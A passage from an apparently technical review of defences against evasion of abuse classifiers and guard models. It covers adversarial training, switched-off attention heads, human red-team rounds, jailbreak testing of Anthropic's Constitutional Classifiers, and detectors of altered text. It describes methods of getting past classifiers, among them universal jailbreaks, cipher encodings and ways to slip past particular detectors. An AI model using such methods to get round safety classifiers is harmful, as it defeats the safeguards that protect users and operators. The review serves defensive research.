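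Real alterations also change the vectors differently from the training method. The method can shift every vector in a post slightly, whereas swapping one word moves a single vector a long way. A misspelling may split a word into several parts and so add vectors, which shifting the existing ones cannot imitate. The protection therefore probably carries over to some alterations but not others.

Results on a larger model are mixed. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied FreeLB to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it against character and word changes. Accuracy on altered text rose from 24.5% to 67.3% in fact-checking and from 40.6% to 65.0% on questions about social situations. But accuracy on unaltered text also rose on those two tasks, by 25 and 30 points, so some of the improvement may have come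 from the model learning the task better. On commonsense questions, accuracy on unaltered text rose by six points, while accuracy on altered text fell from 48.0% to 22.1%. Accuracy on altered text also fell on a fourth task. Abouzaid and colleagues call the transfer from shifted vectors to altered words "inconsistent".

### Gradient training, augmentation and switched-off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compare this kind of training with two other defences on toxicity classifiers. The current version of their paper covers BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3. They test each classifier with no defence, with the fast gradient method, with augmentation (retraining with attack examples), and with their own proposal, which switches off two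 attention heads.

An attention head is a small component that determines how much each word's representation draws on the other words in the text. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 each. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one head at a time to zero. A head was important for ordinary classification if this raised the loss on clean text, and they called it vulnerable if this lowered the loss on altered text, because the head had been helping the attack to succeed. Switching off the most vulnerable heads requires no retraining.

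The table shows the effect of switching off two heads. The altered texts in the fourth column were not used to choose the heads, and the last column is for a test set that was half toxic.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no defence | Adversarial accuracy, no defence | Adversarial accuracy, two heads off | Change in clean accuracy, two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 0.1% | 65.7% | −9.6 points |
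| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 0.2% | 75.1% | −19.5 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 0.2% | 24.0% | −0.9 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 0.1% | 32.0% | −0.5 points |

Gradient training did somewhat better than this on ToxiGen. Its best adversarial accuracy was 35.0% for BERT and 38.7% for RoBERTa, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 83.2% and 86.9%. Augmentation did better still on ToxiGen, but it reduced clean accuracy on Jigsaw. Gradient training was unstable on Jigsaw, where BERT's adversarial accuracy fell from 42.7% to 10.9% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that switching off heads matches or beats adversarial training on Jigsaw, and that augmentation is best on ToxiGen. They attribute this difference to the number of heads the classifiers depend on, which is one for Jigsaw and many for ToxiGen.

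According to the paper's abstract, switching off one head lowers clean accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. But switching off RoBERTa's most vulnerable head lowered accuracy on the balanced Jigsaw test set from 79.9% to 68.3%. This happened because the most vulnerable head in each Jigsaw classifier is also the one that matters most for accuracy, according to the current version of the paper. In the first version, the vulnerable heads and the heads that mattered for accuracy were different, which suggested that the weakness could be removed without losing accuracy. The current version's conclusion still describes the two groups as disjoint, although they remain largely separate only on ToxiGen.

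Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried the method on Llama Guard 2, a guard model with eight billion parameters. On ToxiGen, none of the model's ten most important heads were among its ten most vulnerable. Switching off one head raised adversarial accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off four more added only three percentage points. *ASGuard* (2025) describes a related repair for chat models, which rescales the activations responsible for one known weakness instead of setting them to zero.

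### False alarms in the Jigsaw results

The Jigsaw figures are weak evidence about evasion, because most of the altered texts were never abusive. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times. Even if it succeeded on every toxic comment, the other 4,443 altered texts (88%) were non-toxic comments that the attack had pushed towards "toxic". For RoBERTa, with 2,415 successes, the share was at least 76%.

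Adversarial accuracy on Jigsaw therefore mostly measures how well a classifier avoids false alarms on altered text. A program that labelled every comment harmless would catch no abuse, but it would score at least 88% on the texts that fooled BERT, which is higher than the 84.7% BERT reached with five attention heads switched off.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own figures show how much this matters. They varied the share of toxic texts in the test material and measured what switching off two heads did to the Jigsaw classifiers, in percentage points:

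| Share of toxic texts | BERT: gain on altered text | BERT: loss on clean text | RoBERTa: gain on altered text | RoBERTa: loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5 | 0.9 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 36.4 | 9.6 | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 36.9 |

The gains fall in almost a straight line, and extending the line to 100% toxic comments gives a gain of about zero for both models. Switching off the heads therefore seems to have helped the models detect hardly any more of the altered toxic comments. The same calculation for clean text gives losses of about 21 points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa would miss about 41 more of every 100 undisguised toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe these heads as selective detectors of toxicity. Without them, the classifier labels more comments of every kind harmless, much as it would if the operator raised the threshold.

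The ToxiGen results are more encouraging. About half the texts in that attack pool were toxic. With a test mixture that was 90% toxic, switching off two heads improved accuracy on altered text by 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than two points. For RoBERTa at least, this looks like real protection against evasion using the stored attacks.

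The composition of the Jigsaw pool also makes the collapse of gradient training harder to interpret. The collapse resembles a failure in one-step training of image classifiers that *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes robust to one-step attacks and then suddenly loses all its resistance to multi-step ones. According to *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021), this can happen within one epoch, and multi-step training can help prevent it. A remedy that needs less computation is to run a brief multi-step attack after each epoch and stop training when accuracy drops. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues induced the failure by modifying image datasets, so it is plausible that Jigsaw would trigger it and ToxiGen would not. However, they call the mechanism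 poorly understood, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not test their own explanation.

BERT may instead have flagged every altered text as toxic. At most 11.6% of the altered Jigsaw texts for BERT were toxic, so a classifier that flagged every altered text would score about 11%, close to the 10.9% that BERT scored after the collapse. Such a classifier would raise many false alarms but miss no altered abuse. Separate figures for toxic and harmless texts would show which happened.

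### Old attacks on changed models

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no new attack on any of the defended BERT and RoBERTa models. They evidently kept a tenth of the altered texts that had fooled each undefended model and tested the retrained model on those. The adversarial accuracies after retraining correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 503, 242, 512 and 450, and each of these totals is a tenth of the number of successful attacks on the corresponding undefended model.

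This biases the comparison against the undefended classifiers, which score almost zero because the test contains only texts that had already fooled them. In fact, the attack failed to fool RoBERTa on two thirds of the Jigsaw comments. Any other model, defended or not, would probably get some of the stored texts right because its weaknesses are slightly different.

This effect can be large, as it was for Llama Guard 2. Altered ToxiGen texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa misled it in only 8–15% of the cases where it had classified the original correctly, or 31–42% for toxic texts. An attack aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80% of the ToxiGen texts.

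Some of the gain from gradient training may have the same origin. BERT already scored 31.8% on the altered ToxiGen texts after one epoch and never exceeded 35.0% in the following nine. Testing a second undefended BERT, trained from a different random starting point, would show how much of that score is due to the defence. Augmentation may have had a further advantage on ToxiGen if the augmented model was trained on the other nine tenths of the same altered texts. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence for training against shifted vectors because each defended model faced an attack designed against it, although they concern news and film reviews.

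### Differences between demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also sorted altered texts by the group they mention, using 20 groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen, and measured how much accuracy they regained for each group by switching off two attention heads. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose by 90.0 points for comments about Hindus and 81.8 for Buddhists, but by 57.5 for white people, 50.0 for bisexual people and 49.7 for Black people. On ToxiGen, accuracy rose most for statements about Native Americans, by 40.6 points with BERT and 43.2 with RoBERTa, and least for statements about Chinese people and people with disabilities.

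They interpret these differences as evidence that some groups are more vulnerable to attack than others and that this inequality originates in particular heads. The numbers support only the narrower claim that this one defence restores more correct labels for some groups than for others. The attack success rate for each group would show whether attacks succeed more often on texts about one group than another.

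Differences between groups in the share of toxic comments could also explain much of the pattern on Jigsaw. Since switching off heads helps almost only with harmless comments, a group will show a smaller improvement if more of its altered comments are toxic, even if the classifier treats all groups alike. Going by the straight line for BERT above, a group whose comments are one third toxic would improve by about 49 points, close to the figure for Black people. A fair comparison would look at toxic and harmless comments about each group separately, because false alarms silence people who mention their own religion or ethnicity, while missed attacks leave abuse of the group online.

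Another problem is that the ToxiGen samples are small, with 717 altered texts for BERT and 674 for RoBERTa. That is an average of just over 50 per group, so a ten-point difference between two groups could easily be chance.

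## Training on attacks written by people

Attack programs start from an existing abusive post and change its wording. A person can also write something new, such as an insult that contains no insulting word. To get training examples of this kind, researchers pay people to attack the classifier. Retraining on these attacks helps the classifier catch more of what earlier attackers wrote, but people keep finding messages it misses.

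Annotators write and label messages in rounds. They type each message into a web page and immediately see the classifier's decision. In the more careful projects, other annotators then check each label, and an expert settles disagreements. The developers retrain the classifier on the new messages together with the earlier data, and the annotators attack the new version in the next round. Each label comes from a person who has read the message, rather than being carried over from the text the message was based on.

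### What people write that attack programs don't

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages, first with no further requirement and then in a version of the task where the messages had to get past a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. In a comparison of 100 messages of each kind, profanity appeared in 13 of the ordinary messages and none of the attacks. The attacks more often contained figurative language (19 against 11), negation (23 against 12) and abuse that a reader needs knowledge of the world to recognise (14 against 8). A program that swaps letters or synonyms in an openly abusive post would produce few messages like these, because their abuse lies in the sentence as a whole.

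A reply that looks friendly on its own can be cruel as an answer to a particular message. After three rounds of single messages, Dinan and colleagues had the workers write offensive replies within a conversation. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, and their average score rose from 1.6 in the third round to 2.89. (The paper also states that 76.8% of these replies passed, which is hard to reconcile with that score.) After training on such replies, a classifier that also read the preceding messages reached an F1 of 0.664, compared with 0.590 for one that read only the reply. More examples alone would not have closed this gap, because the classifier also needed the earlier messages.

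People can also use slang and symbols that are not on any attack program's list. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, tested a classifier that had already been through four rounds of text-only attacks. It recognised 71.7% of hateful statements that used emoji, but classified 93.4% of matching statements without emoji correctly. After retraining fixed the obvious failures, the annotators writing the attacks turned to irony, satire and mockery. Implied abuse rose from 7% of the hateful entries in the first emoji round to 28% in the third.

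### Earlier rounds and the newest round

As with machine-made attacks, only a fresh round shows how well a retrained classifier resists people who are attacking it now.

Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds and mixed them with nine times as many harmless chat messages. From the second round on, an attack counted as successful only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one. The table gives F1 for offensive messages on test examples from each round.

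| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Plus round 1 | 0.718 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.813 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 0.790 | 0.644 | 0 | 0.789 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 0.782 | 0.621 | 0.599 | 0.780 |
| Plus 3,000 offensive messages written with no classifier to beat | 0.686 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.821 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the researchers kept only messages that those classifiers had accepted. A better measure of progress is how often new messages passed, which fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third. The extra data alone doesn't explain the gains, because training on three thousand offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a classifier hardly helped against the third round (last row).

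*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger project with 20 trained annotators and a RoBERTa classifier. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The annotators also wrote harmless messages that they hoped the classifier would flag. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the label of another entry, for example by changing the target from an ethnic group to the local council.

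The table shows how each classifier scored on the round in which people attacked it, before it trained on any of that round's entries. The last column gives its score on the rounds it had already trained on.

| Round | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | Macro F1, this round | Macro F1, earlier rounds in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 0.448 | None |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 0.661 | 0.902 |
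| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 0.770 | 0.914, 0.771 |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.760 | 0.920, 0.780, 0.759 |

(The paper's text gives the two error columns the other way round, but its figures for each type of hate only add up as shown here.)

Vidgen and colleagues emphasise that the overall error rate fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. The rate of missed hate matters more for evasion, and it did not improve after the second round. Later gains came from fewer false alarms. The annotators were also getting better at the task and writing subtler abuse, so a steady miss rate can still mean a stronger classifier. The last classifier scored 0.780 on the second round, compared with 0.661 for the classifier in use at the time, but it still missed nearly a third of the hateful entries in the newest round. The error rates only partly measure attack success, because annotators wrote the label-reversing edits without seeing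 the classifier's verdict.

Training on earlier rounds did not always improve scores on later ones. Training on the first round raised the score on that round from 0.448 to 0.902 but did not improve scores on the last two rounds, which went from 0.661 to 0.629 and stayed at 0.609. Adding the second round to the training data raised those scores to 0.770 and 0.748. The second round introduced the label-reversing edits and gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to target, so it isn't clear which of the two changes helped.

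By the fourth round, adding more data of the same sort had stopped helping. In a comparison that gave every round equal weight, adding the fourth round's training entries did not improve the score on that round's test entries (0.729 with them, 0.739 without). Part of the reason may be that the annotators often disagreed about the labels. Their agreement fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

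Kirk and colleagues extended this work with three rounds on emoji, using a newer model, DeBERTa, trained on the earlier data. At first, DeBERTa misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' original entries, a higher rate than in the first round on text. Training on about 2,000 emoji entries lowered this rate by 24 percentage points. Another round of training lowered it by only one point, and the model still misclassified over a third of new entries.

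The test scores follow the same pattern, though they pool all three emoji rounds and so don't show the newest round separately. F1 on emoji entries rose from 0.490 to 0.769 after the first retraining, then fell slightly to 0.762 and 0.755. On the four text rounds, F1 barely changed, from 0.847 to 0.844. This partly supports the criticism that adversarial training is reactive, because four rounds of attacks in words had left the classifier vulnerable to attacks using emoji. But the repair was quick, since ten annotators wrote the 2,000 entries in a week and training each DeBERTa model took about 15 hours.

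### Harmless examples that resemble abuse

These projects treat harmless text differently, which seems to affect how many false alarms their classifiers raise. Dinan and colleagues collected only offensive messages and took their harmless ones from ordinary small talk, which looks nothing like an attack. On Wikipedia comments, the final classifier's precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4% while its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, which means it wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many comments as the original classifier. Classifiers trained on machine-altered texts had the same problem when all of those texts were toxic.

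The label-reversing edits address this because when the same emoji or group name appears in both a hateful and a harmless version of a sentence, the classifier can't rely on that feature alone. Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short statements that probe for particular weaknesses. The classifier trained on the first round, before the edits began, correctly classified 91% of the hateful statements but only 67% of the harmless ones. The final classifier reached 95% and 93%. HateCheck may overstate the final classifier's accuracy, because the weaknesses listed for annotators in the second round are similar to those that HateCheck tests.

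In the emoji project, where every entry was paired with a reversed version, accuracy on separate test statements rose from 77.0% to 89.6% for hateful statements and from 79.9% to 82.0% for harmless ones.

### Labour and exposure to abuse

Attacks written by people are far scarcer than machine-made ones, but they aren't necessarily expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid ten annotators £16 an hour and an expert £20 an hour for three weeks. If all eleven worked 40 hours a week, wages would total about £22,000, or less than £4 for each of the 5,912 entries. An operator would have to pay again for each new round of attacks.

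The annotators also spend their days writing and reading hate. In the last two rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' project, the annotators looked for real hateful content online to imitate, and in the fourth round they studied forums hostile to a group they had been assigned. Eleven of the 20 annotators had been targets of online abuse, as had seven of the 11 people on Kirk and colleagues' emoji project. Both teams held daily meetings and followed published guidance on protecting annotators, and Kirk and colleagues also provided mental health support.

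Annotators need training and care, which keeps teams small, and a classifier can learn a small team's habits. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues found that scores dropped substantially when the classifier was tested on entries by annotators whose work was not in its training data. They then drew about half of each test set from annotators left out of the training data. They also banned fill-in-the-blank sentences, which some annotators had used to cover many target groups quickly. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write unrealistic or easy examples. People evading moderation on a real platform have different motives and may write differently from any of these annotators.

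### How long an attacker needs

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long an attacker needed to fool their classifier. The classifier, built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, screened the output of a story generator and had to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. They trained it on three kinds of attack: examples contractors wrote unaided, GPT-3 paraphrases of those examples, and examples contractors wrote with a tool that suggested changes. They removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

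Contractors then needed about twice as long to find a failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The second increase is less certain, because the 95% interval for the 44 minutes is 31 to 67. The tool cancelled most of the benefit of training, since a contractor who used it against the trained classifier needed only six minutes more than one who attacked the original classifier without it.

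The remaining failures also seemed milder, usually implying an injury instead of describing one. This finding is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, including direct descriptions of injury.

Training did not change the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after, which left almost no room for improvement. It also still rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, because Ziegler and colleagues had set the threshold extremely low. That rate is tolerable for a story generator, which can produce another sentence, but a platform could not remove a quarter of its users' harmless posts.

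### Constitutional Classifiers

Guard models can go through the same cycle. At Anthropic, however, human attackers have mainly tested the system and shown where to redesign it, while language models have written most of the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guard models that stop the chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write rules about what is allowed and what isn't, and a language model generates requests and replies that illustrate the rules. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts, and a language model devises further attacks from descriptions of known ones. The training set also includes harmless texts.

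The human testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the chatbot to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions in detail. The table compares the two versions from the 2025 paper with the successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | Refusals | Added computing | Outcome of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of traffic | High | 183 active testers, about 4,700 hours, no universal jailbreak |
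| Improved version | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% | Automated attacks only: 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Successor | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% | About 1,700 hours, one serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

The prototype's record is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform, since a system that refuses almost half of all traffic will also stop many attacks. A public trial in February 2025 was more informative. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the trial. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the trial and planned to use the findings in later versions. That May, it moved the testers from an earlier bounty programme to a new one, which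 targeted the classifiers on its Claude Opus 4 model.

The earlier system judged requests and replies separately, but the successor by Cunningham and colleagues judges each reply together with the request. The same kind of change helped with offensive replies in conversations. To reduce computation, a check of Claude's internal activations that needs very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The researchers evidently also trained on some of the testers' conversations, because they evaluated the check only on conversations from testers whose work had never been used for training.

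The reduction in computing is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in about 198,000 attempts on its successor. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

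The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the earlier design that refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that version, the drop is about a third.

Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. Bounty testers did not find one in an intermediate version of the system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

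Stopping universal jailbreaks is also an easier goal than stopping evasion on a platform. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many detailed answers, so the classifiers can be useful even if they let some answers through. In tests of the prototype, nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues still counted the defence as successful. A platform has to count every abusive post that gets through as a failure, because each one does harm by itself.

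## Detectors that flag altered text

An operator can leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that looks for signs of alteration. The detector scores each post and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The operator usually sets the threshold by running the detector on ordinary text and accepting some false alarms. For most word-swapping attacks on news and long reviews, the best detectors catch more than 90% of the altered texts while flagging one ordinary text in ten. They catch a far smaller share of altered short texts, and researchers have seldom tested them on abusive text.

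### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Altered text often has high perplexity because misspelt or oddly chosen words are improbable in their context. The model reads the post from left to right and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a post of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

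If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 4.5. If an attacker replaces the third word with a synonym whose probability is 0.001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16.8. In a post of 40 words, the same swap would raise it by only 14%, so a detector that scores the whole text can miss a small alteration in a long post. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that averages the token scores within short windows instead.

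The threshold is hard to choose because ordinary text varies widely in perplexity. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) sets it at the highest perplexity observed on legitimate inputs. This avoids false alarms on those inputs, but one unusually high value can raise the threshold so far that most attacks pass. The Gemini paper warns that code, links and mathematics have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. On a social network, slang and dialect would probably cause them too.

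Perplexity also can't reveal an alteration that reads naturally. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety rules. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The paper attributes this to using the filter against the wrong class of attack, since the filter's designers had already warned that it fails on prompts written by people. Much of the abuse that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, such as irony and figurative insults, would presumably also pass because it reads naturally.

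For text in a cipher or another encoding, a simpler test works better. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) measures the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, stores common strings as single tokens and has to break unfamiliar strings into shorter pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits one 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, and an enciphered version into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The test's threshold of 2.92 lies between these values. Across about 120,000 prompts and four tokenizers, the test was 99.7–99.9% accurate, whereas perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary from encoded text.

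Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Chinese and Arabic text also looks encoded by this measure and needs an additional check. The test is less useful for moderating a social network than for screening chatbot prompts, because a chatbot can decode a cipher that most human readers can't. Of the disguises Zychlinski and Kainan tested, most readers could easily follow only the one that replaces letters with digits.

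### Rare words

Attack programs that swap words tend to choose substitutes rarer than the originals. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) used this tendency to build a detector, FGWS, described in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. FGWS replaces the rare words in a post with common synonyms and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls.

Let X be the post, y the label that the classifier gives it, and f(X)_y the classifier's confidence in that label. Let φ(w) be the natural logarithm of the number of times the word w occurs in the classifier's training texts. FGWS then works as follows:

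1. Collect the rare words: E = { x in X : φ(x) < δ }.
2. For each rare word x, find the most frequent candidate in a set S(x) of synonyms and words with similar vectors: x′ = argmax over w in S(x) of φ(w).
3. Replace x with x′ wherever φ(x′) > φ(x). The result is a new text, X′.
4. Flag the post if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

When an alteration lowers the insult's score from 0.97 to 0.40, the classifier labels it harmless with a confidence of 0.60. If the swaps undo the alteration and the score returns to 0.97, confidence in "harmless" falls to 0.03. This drop of 0.57 is large enough for FGWS to flag the post. An innocent post with rare words is normally still labelled harmless after the swaps, so FGWS does not flag it.

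Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of ordinary texts in a validation set. They chose δ by generating attack examples and picking the cut-off that detected them best. In tests on RoBERTa, FGWS caught 76–92% of successful attacks on long film reviews and 57–75% on short ones, with false positive rates of 9.3% and 11.4%. On both datasets, it did best against the attack used to generate the examples for choosing δ.

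Alterations to short reviews are harder to detect, partly because the substitutes are closer in frequency to the words they replace. In long reviews, one attack program's substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer than the original words, or about seven times rarer excluding substitutes that never occurred in the training texts. In short reviews, the corresponding figures were about seven and two.

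FGWS has few words to replace when an attacker uses common words. Mozes and colleagues tried restricting the attack programs to substitutes as frequent as the originals, which made the attacks much less effective because they had fewer words to choose from. The experiment did not show whether FGWS could detect the attacks that still worked. Misspellings are also a problem for FGWS because a misspelt word has no synonyms to look up. For this reason, *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) reports no FGWS results for two character-level attacks.

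A newer detector, *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also compares confidence before and after a change, but it finds the suspicious words with ELECTRA, a model trained to spot which words in a text another model had replaced. It masks the five most suspicious tokens, classifies the text again and flags it if confidence in the original label changes by more than about 0.3. It needs no attack examples or list of synonyms, but it needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the post. In a 16-word post, the five masks could cover almost a third of the text, which might change the verdict on an innocent post.

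### Density in feature space

The density method uses the classifier's internal representation of a post instead of its words. A BERT-type classifier condenses the post into 768 numbers, called features, just before it produces a score. Ordinary posts with the same label form a cluster in the space of these features. Attack programs usually stop altering a post as soon as its label changes, so altered posts tend to lie near the boundary between clusters, where ordinary posts are scarce.

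Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, model each cluster as a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. They prepare the detector in three steps:

1. Run up to 8,000 of the classifier's own training texts through the classifier and record their features.
2. Reduce the 768 features to 100 with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). This finds the directions along which the texts differ most, including curved patterns that ordinary PCA would miss.
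3. For each class k, estimate a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which records how the features vary together. To keep unusual texts from distorting the estimates, use only the most compact subset of the class, which by default contains just over half the texts.

For a new post with reduced features z and predicted label y, the detector calculates the density

p(z | y) = (2π)^(−50) · det(Σ_y)^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y) )

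and flags the post if the result is below a threshold. The exponent of −50 is half the number of features, with a minus sign.

The last factor measures distance from the centre of the cluster relative to its width in each direction. Suppose there were only two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text two units from the centre would have 61% of the peak density (e^−0.5) if it differed along the first feature, but 0.03% (e^−8) if it differed along the second, because ordinary texts hardly vary in that direction.

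Reducing the features to 100 matters because the method divides by the variance. In the original 768 dimensions, the smallest variances were around 10⁻¹², so a tiny error in estimating the mean could dominate the result. With BERT on restaurant reviews, a plain Gaussian fitted to all 768 features caught only 39–42% of altered texts at a 10% false positive rate. With both corrections, it caught 93–100%.

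Yoo and colleagues designed the method to detect swapped words, but it also worked on a character-level attack. Its area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a detector separates altered texts from ordinary ones, was 91–93%, compared with 55–71% for perplexity and 50% for guessing.

The method needs access to the classifier's features, which an operator has for its own models but usually not for a classifier it rents from another company. It may also flag innocent posts that are unlike the training texts, such as posts about a new event or in an unfamiliar dialect. An attacker who knows about the detector can make altered text harder to detect by aiming for the middle of the wrong cluster instead of its edge.

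### Detectors trained on attack examples

A detector can also learn to recognise altered text from examples. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, trained a BERT model, DISP, to classify each token as altered or unaltered. The training data are texts with sampled character and word changes, with each token labelled as altered or not. BERT turns each token and its context into a vector Tᵢ, and DISP calculates two scores from it, w₁ · Tᵢ + b₁ for "altered" and w₀ · Tᵢ + b₀ for "unaltered". It flags the token if the first score is higher, so it needs no separate threshold.

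The table shows how well DISP identified altered tokens in film reviews. Precision and recall here refer to altered tokens instead of prohibited posts.

| Alteration | Short reviews: precision | Short reviews: recall | Long reviews: precision | Long reviews: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character inserted | 97% | 89% | 92% | 51% |
| Character deleted | 91% | 88% | 82% | 49% |
| Characters swapped | 96% | 87% | 89% | 50% |
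| Random word substituted | 84% | 65% | 52% | 39% |
| Word with a similar vector substituted | 48% | 55% | 20% | 21% |

DISP detected misspellings well but plausible substitute words poorly, even though it was trained on both. It was still much better than an ordinary spelling checker, which found 81–94% of the character changes in long reviews but flagged more than 20 unaltered words for each altered one. A detector based on spelling alone would produce even more false alarms on informal posts.

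Mozes and colleagues compared DISP with FGWS on word-swapping attacks at similar false positive rates. FGWS caught more altered texts in six of eight comparisons, even though it uses a simple rule about rare words and DISP is trained on attacks. However, DISP also covers misspellings.

Another trained detector, WDR, learns from changes in the classifier's output instead of from the words of a post. It removes each word in turn, records how the output changes, and passes the list of changes to a second model trained on altered and ordinary texts. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) reports that WDR, trained on one combination of classifier, dataset and attack, still detected most altered texts when used on others. WDR can therefore work on attacks that were not in its training data, at least when they also swap words.

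However, the results depend heavily on the dataset. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, trained WDR separately for each dataset and tested it on equal numbers of altered and ordinary texts, so guessing would score 50%. WDR was 92–94% accurate on news but 56–77% accurate on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. FGWS scored 82–84% on the same reviews.

### Which detectors depend on known attacks

The table compares what each detector needs, including the time it took to check 2,444 news texts. Zhu and colleagues measured these times for their comparison with RTD-Guard. Classifying the texts without a detector took 8.9 seconds.

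| Detector | Attack examples | Use of the classifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | None | 123 s |
| FGWS | To choose the frequency cut-off | Two classifications per post | 78 s |
| RTD-Guard | None | Two classifications per post | 35 s |
| Robust density | None | Internal features | 64 s |
| DISP | For training | None | Not measured |
| WDR | For training | About one classification per word | 384 s |

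Furniturewala and Zubiaga criticise defences as merely reactive. This applies fully to DISP and WDR, which have to learn from existing attacks, but only partly to FGWS, which uses attack examples to set a single number. Perplexity, RTD-Guard and robust density need only ordinary text, so an operator can set them up without knowing of any attack. An operator who retrains the classifier must also refit the density model, which took Yoo and colleagues only about 25 seconds.

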